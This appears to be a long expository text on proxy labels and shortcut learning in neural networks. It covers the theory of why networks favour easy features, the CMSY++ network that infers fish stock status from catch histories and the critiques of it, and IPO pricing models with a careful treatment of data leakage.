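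The results are simplest when the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin. If a cluster holds a share π of the data and s is the average variance within clusters, its component has the eigenvalue s + π and, after training with squared error, the weight π/(s + π). For example, if two majority clusters each hold 45 per cent of the data, two minority clusters each hold 5 per cent, and s is 0.25, the eigenvalues are 0.70 and 0.30. When the error in a majority component has fallen to 1 per cent of its initial value, the error in a minority component is still at 14 per cent. After training, the weights are 0.64 and 0.17, so a majority component still has nearly four times the influence of a minority component.

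That lasting advantage depends on the scatter within the clusters. With s at 0.01, the final weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and with no scatter they are equal. Lim and colleagues therefore criticise Hermann and colleagues' assumption that the data are tightly grouped, since real photographs vary widely. But their own analysis requires a linear network and clusters with the same spread in every direction. Their result about learning speed, but not the one about final weights, also requires an infinitely wide network.

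To check whether the pattern extends to real networks, the researchers trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photos. They inspected the network's test predictions to find the rule it had learned in place of the correct one. The labels this rule assigns aligned better with the kernel's leading components than the correct labels did. This result supports the link between availability and shortcuts, but because the researchers chose the rule after seeing the predictions, it does not show that anyone could have predicted the shortcut in advance.

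### Random batches and noisy data

Networks usually train on small random batches of the training cases. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that this randomness reduces reliance on shortcuts. They model each case as a player in a game with two strategies, changing the weights to strengthen the core feature or changing them to strengthen the shortcut. A player's payoff is the reduction in its own loss, and a strategy with a higher payoff spreads to more players. A case's payoff is higher when the others in its batch use the same strategy, so the game has two stable outcomes, in which every case strengthens the core feature or every case strengthens the shortcut.

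When random switches between strategies are rare, training on the whole dataset at once provably leads to the shortcut outcome, while training on random batches from a large enough dataset leads to the core outcome. This is because a few examples that strengthen the core feature can land in the same batch by chance, where they make up a large share and receive a higher payoff.

These theorems rest on strong assumptions. The network must already contain separate subnetworks for the core feature and the shortcut, the two strategies must change the weights in perpendicular directions, and there are limits on how far each subnetwork has trained. Li and colleagues looked for such subnetworks in a network trained on handwritten digits, in which colour matched the class in 90 per cent of cases. When they retrained its last layer to recognise digits and colours separately, the digit task used three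 of the 32 neurons that feed that layer and the colour task used a fourth. This fits the assumption of separate subnetworks, but the evidence comes from one small network and a task with only two obvious features.

In the same digit task, smaller batches reduced the measured bias towards colour, while random pixel noise increased it. The researchers give a plausible explanation for the effect of noise. A network that relies on colour cannot classify the exceptions by colour, but it can memorise them from accidental details, and noise adds more of these. Once memorised, the exceptions stop producing the gradient that would have strengthened the core feature.

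Small batches are not enough, however. Truong and Truong trained their six-layer network on batches of 256 photographs, and it still learned to use the border. Li and colleagues themselves warn that a network that relies heavily on a shortcut early in training may not recover.

### Where the explanations disagree

Lim and colleagues find shortcuts in linear networks, whereas Hermann and colleagues find such networks almost unbiased. Much of this conflict arises because they measure different things. The networks in Lim and colleagues' study end up with the linear rule that has the smallest squared error on the training data, and that rule includes the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of the best rule. Both accounts therefore allow that a linear network can fail in deployment, and the non-linear network has an additional bias. A designer could reduce this additional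 bias by changing the network or its training, but reducing reliance that is optimal for the training data requires different data or a different objective.

Researchers also disagree about how much the loss function matters. Puli and colleagues argued in 2023 that the logistic loss is a main cause of reliance on shortcuts, because training continues to enlarge the margin after every answer is right, and it can do so most easily through a strong, easy feature. Lim and colleagues prove that, in their linear setting, heavily penalising large outputs produces the same balance between features as squared error. The shortcut still dominates with that balance, so the continued enlargement of margins cannot be the only cause.

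Another explanation is that the preference exists before training begins. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes findings that even networks with random weights favour simple functions, because of properties of units such as ReLU. This is compatible with gradient starvation if the initial network makes some features easier to extract and training then amplifies that advantage. Earlier experiments by Hermann and Lampinen fit this combined explanation. When two features were equally predictive, the trained network usually favoured the one that had been easier to extract from its activations before training.

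There is evidence that standard image networks rely on shortcuts in real photographs, but the proofs cover much simpler systems, and experiments that adjust one cause at a time mostly use added borders, coloured digits or pasted backgrounds. In 2022, *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* noted that no solid theory explained why large language models learn shortcuts. Truong and Truong conjecture that weight decay might also explain why some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow, but they have not tested this.

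## What happens when a network infers fish stocks from catches?

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) holds more than 20,000 catch histories in its landings database, but the main public collection of stock assessments contains only about 1,200, according to *Artefact and Artifice* (Kell and colleagues, 2022). A stock assessment is a statistical estimate of how many fish remain and how heavily boats are fishing them. It usually draws on catches, research surveys, and the lengths and ages of the fish. Most fisheries have only catch records, so a network that estimates their stocks has to separate the effect of the number of fish from everything else that affects a catch.

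Fisheries scientists write the problem as

C = q × E × B,

where C is the year's catch, B is the biomass and E is the fishing effort, for example the number of days that boats spend fishing. The catchability, q, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. With a catchability of 0.001 and 200 days of effort, boats take a fifth of the stock, so a stock of 1,000 tonnes yields 200 tonnes. If a quota then halves the effort, the catch falls to 100 tonnes. A model fitted while effort was constant would now estimate a stock of 500 tonnes, although the stock is as large as before.

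This is a relationship shift, and a catch of 100 tonnes may look ordinary beside the training data. Ovando, Hilborn and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Estimates of the State of Global Fisheries Depends on Better Data*, describe catch data as "one equation and three unknowns". Quotas are only one influence on fishing effort. Free, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *Blood from a stone*, also mention natural disasters, civil war and the exclusion of foreign fleets.

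Estimates of how many fisheries have collapsed can depend heavily on the measure used. Studies that counted a stock as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its historical maximum found that 24 to 36 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed. Studies that used biomass estimates from stock assessments put the figure at 8 to 14 per cent. Using catch as a proxy may not explain the whole gap, because assessed stocks tend to be in better condition than unassessed ones.

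### Carrying capacity and maximum sustainable yield

Many catch-only methods make up for the missing data with assumptions about how fish populations grow. The carrying capacity, k, is the biomass that the environment would support without fishing. The maximum sustainable yield, or MSY, is the largest catch that boats could take every year without shrinking the stock. A common growth equation, the Schaefer model, connects the two:

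next year's biomass = B + rB(1 − B/k) − C.

Here r is the growth rate of a small population with plenty of food and space. The middle term is the surplus production, the biomass that the stock adds in a year before fishing. It is low when there are few fish to breed or when the stock is close to carrying capacity. It peaks at the MSY, rk/4, when the stock is at half the carrying capacity.

Suppose the stock in the example has a carrying capacity of 2,000 tonnes and a growth rate of 0.4. Its MSY is then 200 tonnes, at a biomass of 1,000 tonnes, so the boats were taking exactly the maximum sustainable catch before the quota. If the quota now holds the catch at 100 tonnes, the stock grows to about 1,290 tonnes in three years and eventually settles at 1,707 tonnes, where its surplus production is also 100 tonnes. But a badly depleted stock of 293 tonnes would produce the same surplus. In general,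 a steady catch C is compatible with two levels of biomass:

B/k = (1 ± √(1 − C/MSY))/2.

At half the MSY, the two solutions for stock size are about 0.85 and 0.15 of carrying capacity. A single year's catch is therefore not enough to tell a healthy, lightly fished stock from a depleted one, so a catch-only method must use other evidence.

### How CMSY++ uses its network

The neural network that Froese and colleagues trained makes this choice using the shape of the whole catch history. It is part of CMSY++, a Bayesian method that starts from ranges of plausible values, called priors, and narrows them with data. CMSY++ needs priors for the stock's growth rate, its carrying capacity, and its biomass near the start, in the middle and at the end of the record. A user who knows the fishery can enter the biomass priors. Otherwise, the network helps to generate them. The previous version, CMSY,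 used fixed if-then rules for this.

The program first estimates the MSY from the largest catches. If the catch peaked in the last five years, it takes the average of the three largest. If the peak came earlier, it takes three quarters of the average of the five largest, on the assumption that a peak followed by a decline was probably above the sustainable level. Once the quota in the example has been in place for more than five years, the program would estimate an MSY of 150 tonnes instead of 200. Froese and colleagues warn against using the method for stocks whose catches have never approached the MSY.

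The network then receives a summary of the catch series, including its overall shape, the difference between its smallest and largest catches, and its slopes in the first and final years. It has one hidden layer of 71 neurons and an output that classifies the biomass as above or below the MSY level, which is half of carrying capacity. The formula uses the plus sign for "above" and the minus sign for "below".

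At a catch of half the MSY, one wrong classification moves the estimate from about 0.85 to 0.15 of carrying capacity. The program gives each estimate a range, but the range for a stock classified as above the MSY level (about 0.58 to 0.90) does not overlap with the range for one classified as below it (about 0.11 to 0.42). When the catch is close to or above the estimated MSY, the program does not use the classification and applies a fixed range of 0.26 to 0.72.

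Finally, the Bayesian model searches for growth rates and carrying capacities that fit both the priors and the recorded catches. It rejects, for example, any combination under which those catches would have wiped out the stock. It then estimates the biomass for every year, with approximate 95 per cent confidence limits.

Froese and colleagues also gave a network the complete catch series, but its predictions were no better. Training the network to distinguish more than two categories, or to predict a continuous value, lowered its accuracy on new stocks. Either the catch series contain little further information about biomass, or 400 training stocks were too few for a network to learn to use it.

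### Results on real and simulated stocks

The researchers had catch and abundance data for 400 real stocks. For the held-out test, they set aside a random 5 per cent of the stocks, trained the network on the rest, and averaged the results over 20 such runs. They also tested it on 24 simulated stocks, one for each combination of four growth rates and six 50-year histories of rising, falling or steady biomass. They knew the true biomass of these stocks because they had generated it.

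| Year classified | Accuracy on training stocks | Accuracy on held-out real stocks | Correct on simulated stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99.0% | 67.5% | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Intermediate | 98.9% | 90.6% | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| End | 99.7% | 91.0% | 12 of 23 (52%) |

The held-out figures are averages over small tests. Only stocks with a catch below the estimated MSY counted, about 14 to 17 in each run. Accuracy for the start year ranged from 43 to 93 per cent between runs.

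On the simulated stocks, the network did about as well as guessing for the start and end years. It scored 67 per cent for the intermediate year by classifying all 24 stocks as below the MSY level, which 16 of them were. A rule that always answered "below", whatever the catches, would have scored the same. If one answer was also much more common among the real stocks, that could account for some of the 90.6 per cent accuracy there.

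The network's classification errors usually led to errors in the final estimate. The confidence limits contained the true biomass for 10 of the 12 stocks whose end year it classified correctly, but for only 2 of the 11 it got wrong. The network misclassified all four stocks that had declined and then recovered. One of these, a slow-growing stock, had recovered to 0.57 of carrying capacity. CMSY++ estimated it at 0.13, with limits of 0.06 and 0.24, which might have led a manager to close a healthy fishery.

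Froese and colleagues also report that for 94 per cent of the 400 real stocks, the limits contained the biomass estimated with the help of abundance data. This figure is weak evidence of how well the limits would work for new stocks, because the network had trained on those same 400 and classified them almost perfectly.

### Why accuracy fell on the simulated stocks

The researchers chose training stocks whose catch and biomass followed their growth equation, so that the network could learn the typical patterns. They also cut recent years from some series when catches had fallen for reasons other than a small or shrinking stock. This was a reasonable way to teach a network how catch relates to biomass, but it removed many of the cases in which catch is a poor proxy. The held-out stocks came from the same collection, so they lacked many of those cases too. The 91 per cent accuracy therefore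 describes how well the network does when catches track biomass, and a user often cannot know in advance whether they do.

The network had also learned to treat low catches at the start of a record as a sign of plentiful fish. This was usually correct for real stocks, because boats had barely begun to exploit many of them fifty years ago. Half of the simulated stocks instead started with low catches and low biomass, which accounts for 5 of the 11 errors in the start year. In the other six, the stocks started out large and the simulation imposed heavy catches to reduce them, a combination that Froese and colleagues consider rare in real fisheries. Relying on low early catches as a shortcut could also mislead the network about a real fishery whose records begin after a collapse.

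The labels were themselves estimates, and the model that produced them used abundance data along with the same catches and growth equation as CMSY++. If boats report a smaller share of their catch each year, the false decline enters the network's inputs and may also distort its labels, so the network could score well by reproducing the error. Abundance data limit this problem but don't remove it. The held-out score also can't show whether the growth equation is correct, because the labels were produced using that equation.

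Froese and colleagues write that the approach will not work if catches change sharply because of demand or new legal protection, or if warmer water or the loss of a predator changes the carrying capacity. If a government closes a fishery completely, the catch is zero however many fish there are.

### Independent tests of catch-only methods

Scientists were arguing about catch-only methods long before anyone added a neural network. In *Nature* in 2013, Daniel Pauly defended catch data, while Ray Hilborn and Trevor Branch argued that catches were a misleading measure of abundance. Pauly later co-authored the CMSY++ paper, and Hilborn co-authored two of the critical studies. All the independent tests below predate CMSY++'s publication in 2023, so they concern its predecessors and similar methods, not its network.

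Free and colleagues compared 11 catch-only methods on 135 real stocks and 5,491 simulated ones. The estimates were imprecise and biased, especially for lightly fished stocks. On the simulated stocks, the typical error was between 32 and 60 per cent, compared with 9 to 16 per cent for age-based assessments with high-quality data in similar simulations. Once the researchers allowed for agreement by chance, all but two methods were poor at classifying stocks as underexploited, fully exploited or overexploited. Each of those two did better only on the collection of stocks its developers had trained it on.

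Ovando and colleagues sorted 393 assessed stocks into the three FAO categories of underfished, maximally sustainably fished and overfished. Random guessing was right for 34 per cent of stocks, and their own models averaged 43 per cent. That is 29 per cent better than a random guess according to the paper's summary, but 25 per cent better according to its results section. The average includes models that supplemented catches with regional data on fishing effort or management quality, so it does not show how well catch data works alone. But it suggests that adding coarse regional data does not solve the problem.

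When the researchers gave the same kind of model an accurate record of how each stock's abundance had changed, it was right for 69 per cent of stocks. The growth model was therefore not the main obstacle. The 69 per cent figure is an upper bound, however, because the abundance record came from the same assessments used to judge the answers.

Kell and colleagues asked how much of a catch-only estimate comes from the catches and how much from the prior for the final year. They used the if-then rules of the older CMSY, which set this prior from the ratio of the latest catch, smoothed over three years, to the largest. If the ratio is above 0.8, for instance, the rules place the stock between 0.4 and 0.8 of carrying capacity. In the quota example, the ratio would be 0.5 after three years, and the rules would place the stock between 0.01 and 0.4, although it would actually be at about 0.65.

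On 85 assessed stocks, the full catch-only model separated those above the MSY level from those below it with a c-statistic of about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing. The if-then rules that supplied its rough initial guess did equally well alone, so running the catches through the growth model added almost nothing. With an abundance record, the c-statistic was between 0.76 and 0.80, though the record again came from the reference assessments. The catch-only model also could not detect whether current fishing was too heavy.

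Kell and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a catch-only model by the usual method of withholding some observations and predicting them, because the only observations are the catches, and the model cannot run without them. They also conclude that managers cannot use such a model to monitor a quota, because the quota determines the next catches. Free and colleagues describe a related paradox in which restricting fishing because of a catch-only estimate weakens the connection between catch and biomass, so the next estimate may be less accurate.

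In *A history and evaluation of catch‐only stock assessment models*, Ovando, Free and colleagues (2021) find that developers often report good performance, but later tests on new fisheries show imprecise and biased estimates. Ovando and colleagues attribute much of this to how little information the shape of a catch history contains about the stock. If they are right, a larger network would not help.

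### The reply from the developers of CMSY++

Froese and colleagues answer that the network is an optional aid and users should replace its output with local knowledge wherever they can. Their table translates ordinary descriptions into priors. A fishery with high profits and many large fish gets a range of 0.4 to 0.8 of carrying capacity, while one that has collapsed or closed gets 0.01 to 0.2. They compare this to a doctor asking about a patient's history before the examination. In their view, most independent tests used the default priors and so did not really test the method.

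There is also evidence that the catches can correct a bad prior. For plaice in the eastern English Channel, a user had set the starting biomass at 0.01 to 0.1 of carrying capacity, and CMSY++ moved the estimate to almost 0.2, in line with the model that also used abundance data. But the simulations suggest that such corrections are unreliable, since 9 of the 11 wrong classifications in the end year led to wrong estimates.

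The reply is a reasonable defence of CMSY++ as a whole, but it is less helpful for judging the network, because an expert's prior adds information that the catches lack. Users without such an expert depend most on the default. Froese and colleagues acknowledge that good prior information was often unavailable for countries at low latitudes, although they say the results still matched what was known of the fisheries there. Only 36 of the 400 training stocks were tropical, while 282 came from the North Atlantic and North Pacific.

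Their other defence is that they designed the simulated stocks to be extreme, and that a network will do badly on patterns it has never encountered. This is a fair explanation of the low scores, and the 48 to 67 per cent should not be read as the accuracy to expect in practice. But real stocks can also have low catches and high biomass. Ovando and colleagues examined 26 stocks in detail. Most were above the MSY level, and several had catches far below their historical peaks. CMSY with its default settings classified nearly all 26 as overfished.

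The two sides also disagree about what to check the estimates against. Froese and colleagues prefer to compare CMSY++ with the same growth model given more data. The critics compare catch-only estimates with published assessments, many of which use more complex models that track fish by age. Froese and colleagues argue that those models can overstate how quickly small stocks grow. Both standards are model estimates, so neither provides the reference measurements needed to resolve the disagreement.

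The critics' tests may be too harsh. Assessed fisheries usually have quotas, which disrupt the link between catch and biomass, whereas catches in an unmanaged fishery may follow the stock more closely. Ovando and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest testing catch-only models on the early records of fisheries that are now managed. They did not run that test, but they doubt it would reverse their conclusion, because Free and colleagues also found that such models performed poorly on simulated stocks.

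### Catch per unit effort

If effort is recorded, dividing the catch by it gives the catch per unit effort (CPUE), which equals qB. In the example, boats caught one tonne per day both before the quota and just after it, so CPUE correctly shows that the stock had not changed. Three years later, they would be catching about 1.29 tonnes per day, so CPUE would show the stock's recovery even though the annual catch was still 100 tonnes.

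Catch per unit effort (CPUE) is a reliable measure of a fish stock only while catchability stays the same. Better engines and fish-finding equipment raise catchability, and Ovando and colleagues assume an increase of 2.6 per cent a year in some of their models. At that rate, catchability would be 29 per cent higher after ten years, so a constant CPUE would mean the stock had fallen by 23 per cent.

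Very heavy fishing causes the opposite error. Boats cannot catch more fish than there are, so each additional day adds less to the catch. Ovando and colleagues therefore replace qE, the share of the stock that boats catch in the simple equation, with 1 − e^(−qE). For a stock of 1,000 tonnes, this makes little difference at 200 days, when the catch is 181 tonnes instead of 200. At 2,000 days the catch is 865 tonnes, so CPUE is less than half its value at 200 days, even though the season began with the same stock.

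Catch per unit effort (CPUE) can also stay high while a stock declines if boats keep finding the remaining shoals. Scientists can allow for this by treating CPUE as proportional to B^β, where B is the size of the stock and β is 1 if CPUE changes in proportion to it. If β is 0.5, CPUE falls by only half when the stock shrinks to a quarter of its size. *Factors affecting the relative abundance in an overfished stock* (2023), a study of red grouper in the Gulf of Mexico, notes that assessments commonly assume a β of about 1 and that this assumption often fails.

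Recent assessments tend to add catch per unit effort (CPUE) or another measure of abundance to the catches. *Data-Limited Stock Status Assessment of Bonga Shad* (2026) applies CMSY++ to two West African species, along with one method that uses an abundance index and another that uses both catch and CPUE. If the methods disagree, researchers at least learn that the answer depends on the proxy. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because CMSY++ and the combined model use the same catches and the same growth equation.

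*Conservation and exploitation status of skate species* (2026) uses the combined model for two species of skate around the Balearic Islands. For one of them, the catch record since 1964 is partly an estimate, because the market recorded skates as a group and researchers had to calculate each species' share. *Climate-Driven Variation in Yellowfin Tuna Productivity* (2026) combines Pacific tuna catches with four CPUE series from different longline fleets. Comparing the fleets can reveal a change in one fleet's catchability, but not an improvement in equipment that all of them adopt.

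Many fisheries lack effort records for individual species. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing catch-based stock assessment in data-limited fisheries with proxy CPUE indicators*, studied a substitute for these records, using chub mackerel in the Yellow Sea. They divided the total catch by a broad measure of effort, such as the number of fishing vessels or their combined engine power. When the catch records contained large errors, the resulting estimates varied half as much as those from a catch-only method. They also held up in simulations with changing catchability. But a stable estimate can still be wrong, for example if a fleet's total engine power rises because boats are pursuing other fish.

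Ovando and colleagues had less success with broad effort data. In their study of 26 stocks, adding CPUE calculated from regional effort made their estimates slightly worse, probably because some stocks had low catches and high biomass. They also found that an abundance record covering only the most recent quarter of a fishery's history increased the average error, because it doesn't show how large the stock used to be. Adding a short CPUE series may therefore not improve the estimates.

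### Networks that predict catch rates

Catch per unit effort (CPUE) can also be a network's label. *Ecological Modelling of Potential Habitats for Indian Mackerel* (2025) describes a network trained on data from 2019 to 2022 to predict CPUE in Indonesia's Banda Sea from conditions such as sea temperature, salinity and currents. If crews change their nets or learn to find mackerel faster, the label changes even if the number of fish stays the same.

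*Convolutional-LSTM approach for temporal catch hotspots (CATCH)* (Agmata and Guðmundsson, 2025) presents a network that forecasts where boats off Iceland are likely to find fish. Its title refers to catches, but its summary refers to the probability density of fish stocks. The difference is unimportant to a captain planning a trip, who wants to predict the catch itself. It matters to a manager who wants to know how many fish are left, because the catch is only a proxy for that number.

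Effort alone might also contain information about the stock, because boats tend to go where fishing is good. *Estimating Fish Abundance from the Behavior of Fishing Fleets* sets out to test whether satellite-era records of vessel activity can predict the abundance that research surveys find off western North America. Heavy fishing may indicate either a rich ground or a depleted one close to port.

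That study addresses a weakness in the held-out test of CMSY++. Besides random splits of the data, it includes models trained on waters off Washington and Oregon and tested off California, and models trained on 2012 and 2013 and tested on the next four years. These splits are closer to how people would use the model, in places and years without surveys. They are still a mild test, and according to the study, a model trained in Alaska might perform terribly in Africa.

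### Predicting prawns from rainfall

A network can sometimes avoid catch-based proxies by predicting a stock's size from its causes. Banana prawns in northern Australia are short-lived, and their numbers vary greatly from year to year with the weather. In *MEY for a short-lived species*, Kompas and Chu developed a neural network that uses rainfall to predict how many prawns will be available. They wanted to estimate the maximum economic yield, the catch that brings the fleet the greatest profit.

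The fishery's managers were using a catch-rate trigger, a rule that uses CPUE to decide when to stop fishing. Kompas and Chu argue that this leads to too much fishing if large catches push down the price. Suppose a boat spends $5,000 on another day's fishing and catches prawns worth $6,000, but the extra supply lowers the value of the fleet's other prawns by $2,000. The boat makes $1,000, but the fleet as a whole loses $1,000. Managers could not detect this loss from CPUE even if it measured the stock perfectly, because profit also depends on the price.

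In the case study, the network fitted the data better than the CPUE approach and made better predictions. Rainfall is also unaffected by quotas or new engines, and managers can measure it before the season starts. But it is still a proxy for the number of prawns. For instance, a dam that reduced the flow of fresh water to the coast could change the relationship between rainfall and prawn numbers without changing the rainfall records.

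## What does a network learn about an offering's value from share prices after listing?

Nobody can directly measure what a company is worth, so a proxy for its value can't be checked against a direct measurement. The problem is most acute in an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public. The company, called the issuer, usually hires an investment bank, the underwriter, to help set an offer price and find buyers. In a fixed-price offering, the issuer announces the price before investors apply for shares. In a book-built offering, it announces a price range, investors bid within that range, and the issuer sets the final price after the bidding. The shares have no market price until trading begins.

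Suppose an issuer offers shares at $20 and they close at $26 on the first day. The first-day return is (26 − 20)/20, or 30 per cent, and economists call the gap underpricing. If the issuer sold 10 million shares, it received $200 million for shares that the market valued at $260 million at the close. Giudici and Vismara (2021), in *IPOs and Entrepreneurial Firms*, describe underpricing and fees as the two major losses for issuers, and cite a 1987 estimate that together they can reach 30 per cent of the capital raised.

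An issuer might therefore train a network on past offerings, with facts about each company as inputs and its first-day closing price as the label. Suppose this company's future profits are worth $22 a share, and scarce shares and investor optimism add another $4 to the price. If similar companies in the training data had a similar excess, the network would learn to predict the excess along with the value, as in the decomposition for proxy labels, and would output about $26 for this company.

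Whether that is a fault depends on who uses the network. A trader who plans to sell on the first day wants to predict the closing price, so for her it is the target and not a proxy. An investor who plans to hold the shares for ten years is more interested in the $22. The issuer wants to know the highest price at which the whole issue would sell. Nobody has recorded that price, and it could differ from both figures.

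### Networks trained on first-day prices

Researchers have been building such networks for three decades. Jain and Nag's *Artificial Neural Network Models for Pricing Initial Public Offerings* (1995) used publicly available financial data to price new issues and reported significant economic gains. *A feature engineering based model architecture for modeling initial public offerings* (Vaidynathan, Kayal and Maiti, 2025) describes an early network that predicted the first-day close from 11 figures specific to the firm. *Predicting mispricing of initial public offerings* (Reber, Berry and Toms, 2005) compared networks with linear regression and concluded that allowing for non-linear effects and interactions between inputs was potentially useful to investors who buy new shares to resell them immediately. It also used sensitivity analysis to explain the networks' predictions.

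*Experimenting with Multi-modal Information to Predict Success of Indian IPOs* (2024) trained neural networks and other models on Indian offerings up to 2022 and tested them on those of 2023. The labels were the opening, highest and closing prices on the first day, each compared with the offer price. The inputs included the company's accounts, text from its prospectus (the document that describes the company to investors), economic statistics, recent market movements and demand for the company's shares.

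One network predicted whether shares in the 57 test offerings from the main market would close above their offer price. Its c-statistic was 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the fraction of predicted rises that were right with the fraction of actual rises it found, was 0.911. Always predicting a rise would have scored 0.904, because about four in five of these shares rose.

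Traders in India buy and sell shares informally before they list, and the grey market premium is the amount by which this informal price exceeds the offer price. For main-market offerings in 2023, the premium predicted the first-day return at the opening more accurately than any of the models, with an average error of 9 percentage points against 17 for the best model. For small companies, the best model was more accurate, with an average error of 24 points against 53 for the premium. When the label is a market price, an earlier price for the same shares can be an excellent input, but it reflects much of the same market mood. An investor also needs to know when each premium was recorded, because one set after applications closed could not have helped her decide whether to apply.

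### Leakage

Leakage is a different fault from a proxy label. It is the use in training of information that will not exist when the prediction has to be made. A network trained to predict closing prices from last year's accounts has a proxy label but no leakage. A network for the first-day trader would have the right label, but if its inputs included the first hour's trading volume, she could not use it before trading began. The two faults need separate fixes, because a better label leaves the leaked input in place, and removing that input does not make the closing price a measure of future profits.

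Both faults appear in a study of 299 Indian companies that listed between 2005 and 2018. In *A New Modus Operandi for Determining Post-IPO Pricing*, Singh, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict share prices 3, 6 and 12 months after listing. They scored it by relative error, which is its squared error divided by the squared error of always predicting the average price. On held-out companies, the relative errors were 0.16, 0.13 and 0.23, so the network appeared to explain between 77 and 87 per cent of the variation in price.

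But its inputs included share prices from after the listing. The six-month price was the most important of these for predicting the 12-month price. A shareholder can supply that figure six months after the listing and may find the forecast useful. Singh and colleagues, however, recommend their findings to small investors deciding whether to buy a new issue, who cannot know any of the later prices.

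Three less obvious inputs also depended on hindsight:

- One was the number of years since the company listed, which ran from 1 to 15 in the data. For a company that is pricing its shares now, the number is zero. In the training data, it identified the year of the offering.
- Another marked 2008 and 2013 as years of financial shock. An investor in January 2008 did not know that the year would deserve the mark, although the network made little use of this input.
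- The percentage gain on the first day of trading was also an input. It is known by that evening, which is too late for anyone who had to apply for the shares beforehand.

The relative error is also an easy test for share prices. The offer prices ranged from 10 to 1,766 rupees, so a network could beat the average by a wide margin just by learning that shares offered at a high price tend to keep trading at a high price. The price per share depends partly on how many shares a company has issued. If a company splits each share into two, the price should halve, although the company is worth the same. Predicting the return on the offer price, instead of the share price itself, removes this advantage.

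Vaidynathan and colleagues used returns as labels for 15 US offerings, measured over one day, 30 days and six months. Their inputs included the prospectus, the company's profits, and Google search results and search activity from the same period as the return. The six-month model's inputs therefore included how often people searched for the company up to the end of the six months. The prospectus already contained the offer price, so a model that relied on it could not have helped the issuer to choose that price.

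The researchers wanted to make such models easier to interpret, not to forecast accurately, and they scored each model on its own training data to find faults. Even on that data, the first-day model with all the inputs put all 15 companies in the middle of five performance classes. It was right for 6 of them, no better than a rule that always chose that class.

Subscription figures are a more common source of leakage. They show how many times over investors have applied for the shares on offer. In *Prediction of IPO performance from prospectus using multinomial logistic regression*, Alahmadi and Yilmaz (2025) used a statistical model simpler than a neural network to predict the first month's return for 55 Saudi companies. They classed subscription levels among individual and institutional investors as "prospectus characteristics", but a prospectus that invites investors to apply is written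 before those levels are known. The model was right for 71.4 per cent of test cases, but the test included only a tenth of the companies, so one more mistake would have lowered that figure by more than ten points.

*Sector signals* (Singh, Nandy and colleagues, 2026) found that the total subscription rate was the most important input in predicting whether Indian offerings would rise on the first day, accounting for 21 per cent of the total importance of all inputs. The models, which were not neural networks, reached 78 per cent accuracy. The paper advises investors to prioritise subscription data and regulators to require its disclosure in real time. Real-time disclosure matters because an investor who applies before the deadline can use only the figure published so far, and a model trained on final totals may make wrong predictions from that partial figure.

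Using late information is sometimes acceptable. In *Explaining Mispricing of Initial Public Offerings*, Reber and Fong used ordinary regression to compare theories of underpricing in 100 offerings in Singapore. Their explanatory variables included the company's market value at the end of the first day, which depends on the same closing price as the return they were explaining. This may be defensible in a test of whether more valuable firms underprice more, but in a forecast the variable would reveal part of the return being predicted.

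### Dating every input

To check for leakage, an auditor first specifies when the decision is made, because one user can legitimately use an input that is not yet available when another user decides. The auditor then records when each input first became available and removes any that became available after the decision. The table applies this to three decisions.

| Input | Issuer setting the price | Investor applying for shares | Shareholder six months later |
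|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's published accounts | Available | Available | Available |
| Offer price | Not available | Available if fixed; otherwise only the range | Available |
| Final subscription level | Available only in a book-built offering | Not available | Available |
| First-day price and trading volume | Not available | Not available | Available |
| Price six months after listing | Not available | Not available | Available |

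The Indian study from 2024 took some of these precautions. It used subscription figures only up to the day before applications closed, because it was meant to help investors decide on the last day. But its inputs included the final offer price, which for a book-built offering is not set until after that day. An investor could enter the top of the price range instead, provided that the auditor tests the model with the same substitute.

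The relevant date is when a figure was published, not the period it describes. A country's growth rate for 2025 is not known during 2025, and statisticians may later revise it. Google Trends figures can also depend on later events, because they are scaled so that the highest point in the chosen period is 100. A new peak in the fifth month therefore lowers the figures for the first week. Deleting the later data does not correct the earlier figures, so the auditor has to download the data again for a period that ends at the moment of decision.

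A network that prices an offering in June cannot train on the 12-month price of a company that listed the previous December, because that price does not exist yet. A random split between training and test cases ignores this restriction. Singh and colleagues split their companies at random, so their network could train on offerings from 2009 and be tested on offerings from 2008. Training on earlier offerings and testing on later ones comes closer to real use. Colak, Fu and Hasan (2025), in *Predicting IPO First-Day Returns*, did this repeatedly with a rolling window, using 863 variables from before the listing. One of the most influential was the price revision, the change between the issuer's initial price range and its final offer price. A buyer can use this variable once the price is final, but an issuer who is still choosing the price cannot.

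Of the six prediction studies whose inputs are described here in some detail, four used information that an applicant could not have had in that form, and a fifth did so for the offer price in book-built offerings. Published studies can therefore contain leakage, in some cases labelled as information from the prospectus, but these six are not a random sample, so we cannot tell from them how common it is.

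### Is a market price a good measure of value?

The best argument for the market price is that it combines the judgments of many people who risk their own money. They may know things about a company's products or competitors that do not appear in its accounts. The alternatives also rely on proxies. An analyst can estimate future profits and discount them, but the result depends heavily on the growth and interest rates she assumes. She can also compare the company with similar listed companies, but this method reflects current sentiment too, according to *Stock price prediction using multiple valuation methods based on artificial neural networks*, a study of Korean offerings.

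Evidence suggests that first-day prices reflect more than lasting value. The 2024 Indian study mentions press reports that shares in nine of the ten small companies with the largest first-day gains had since fallen below their first-day closing price. It also cites an analysis of 290 Indian offerings that found an average short-term return of 17.9 per cent, which declined sharply after nine months. Some of those falls may reflect bad news that arrived later, so they do not prove that the first price was wrong. *Social Media Emotions and IPO Returns* (2023) tries to measure sentiment more directly, by testing whether emotions investors express online help explain both first-day gains and later underperformance.

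Waiting for a later price removes some of the early excitement. Singh and colleagues stop at 12 months because they expect the market price to have converged with the true value by then. But a later price also reflects a year of news. An airline that listed in mid-2019 would have been worth much less a year later because of the pandemic, even if its offer price had been reasonable. The effects of news about single companies average out over many offerings, but the effects of market-wide news do not if most of the training data come from a few years. Subtracting the return on a market index would reduce the market-wide effects, but not the effects of shocks to a single industry.

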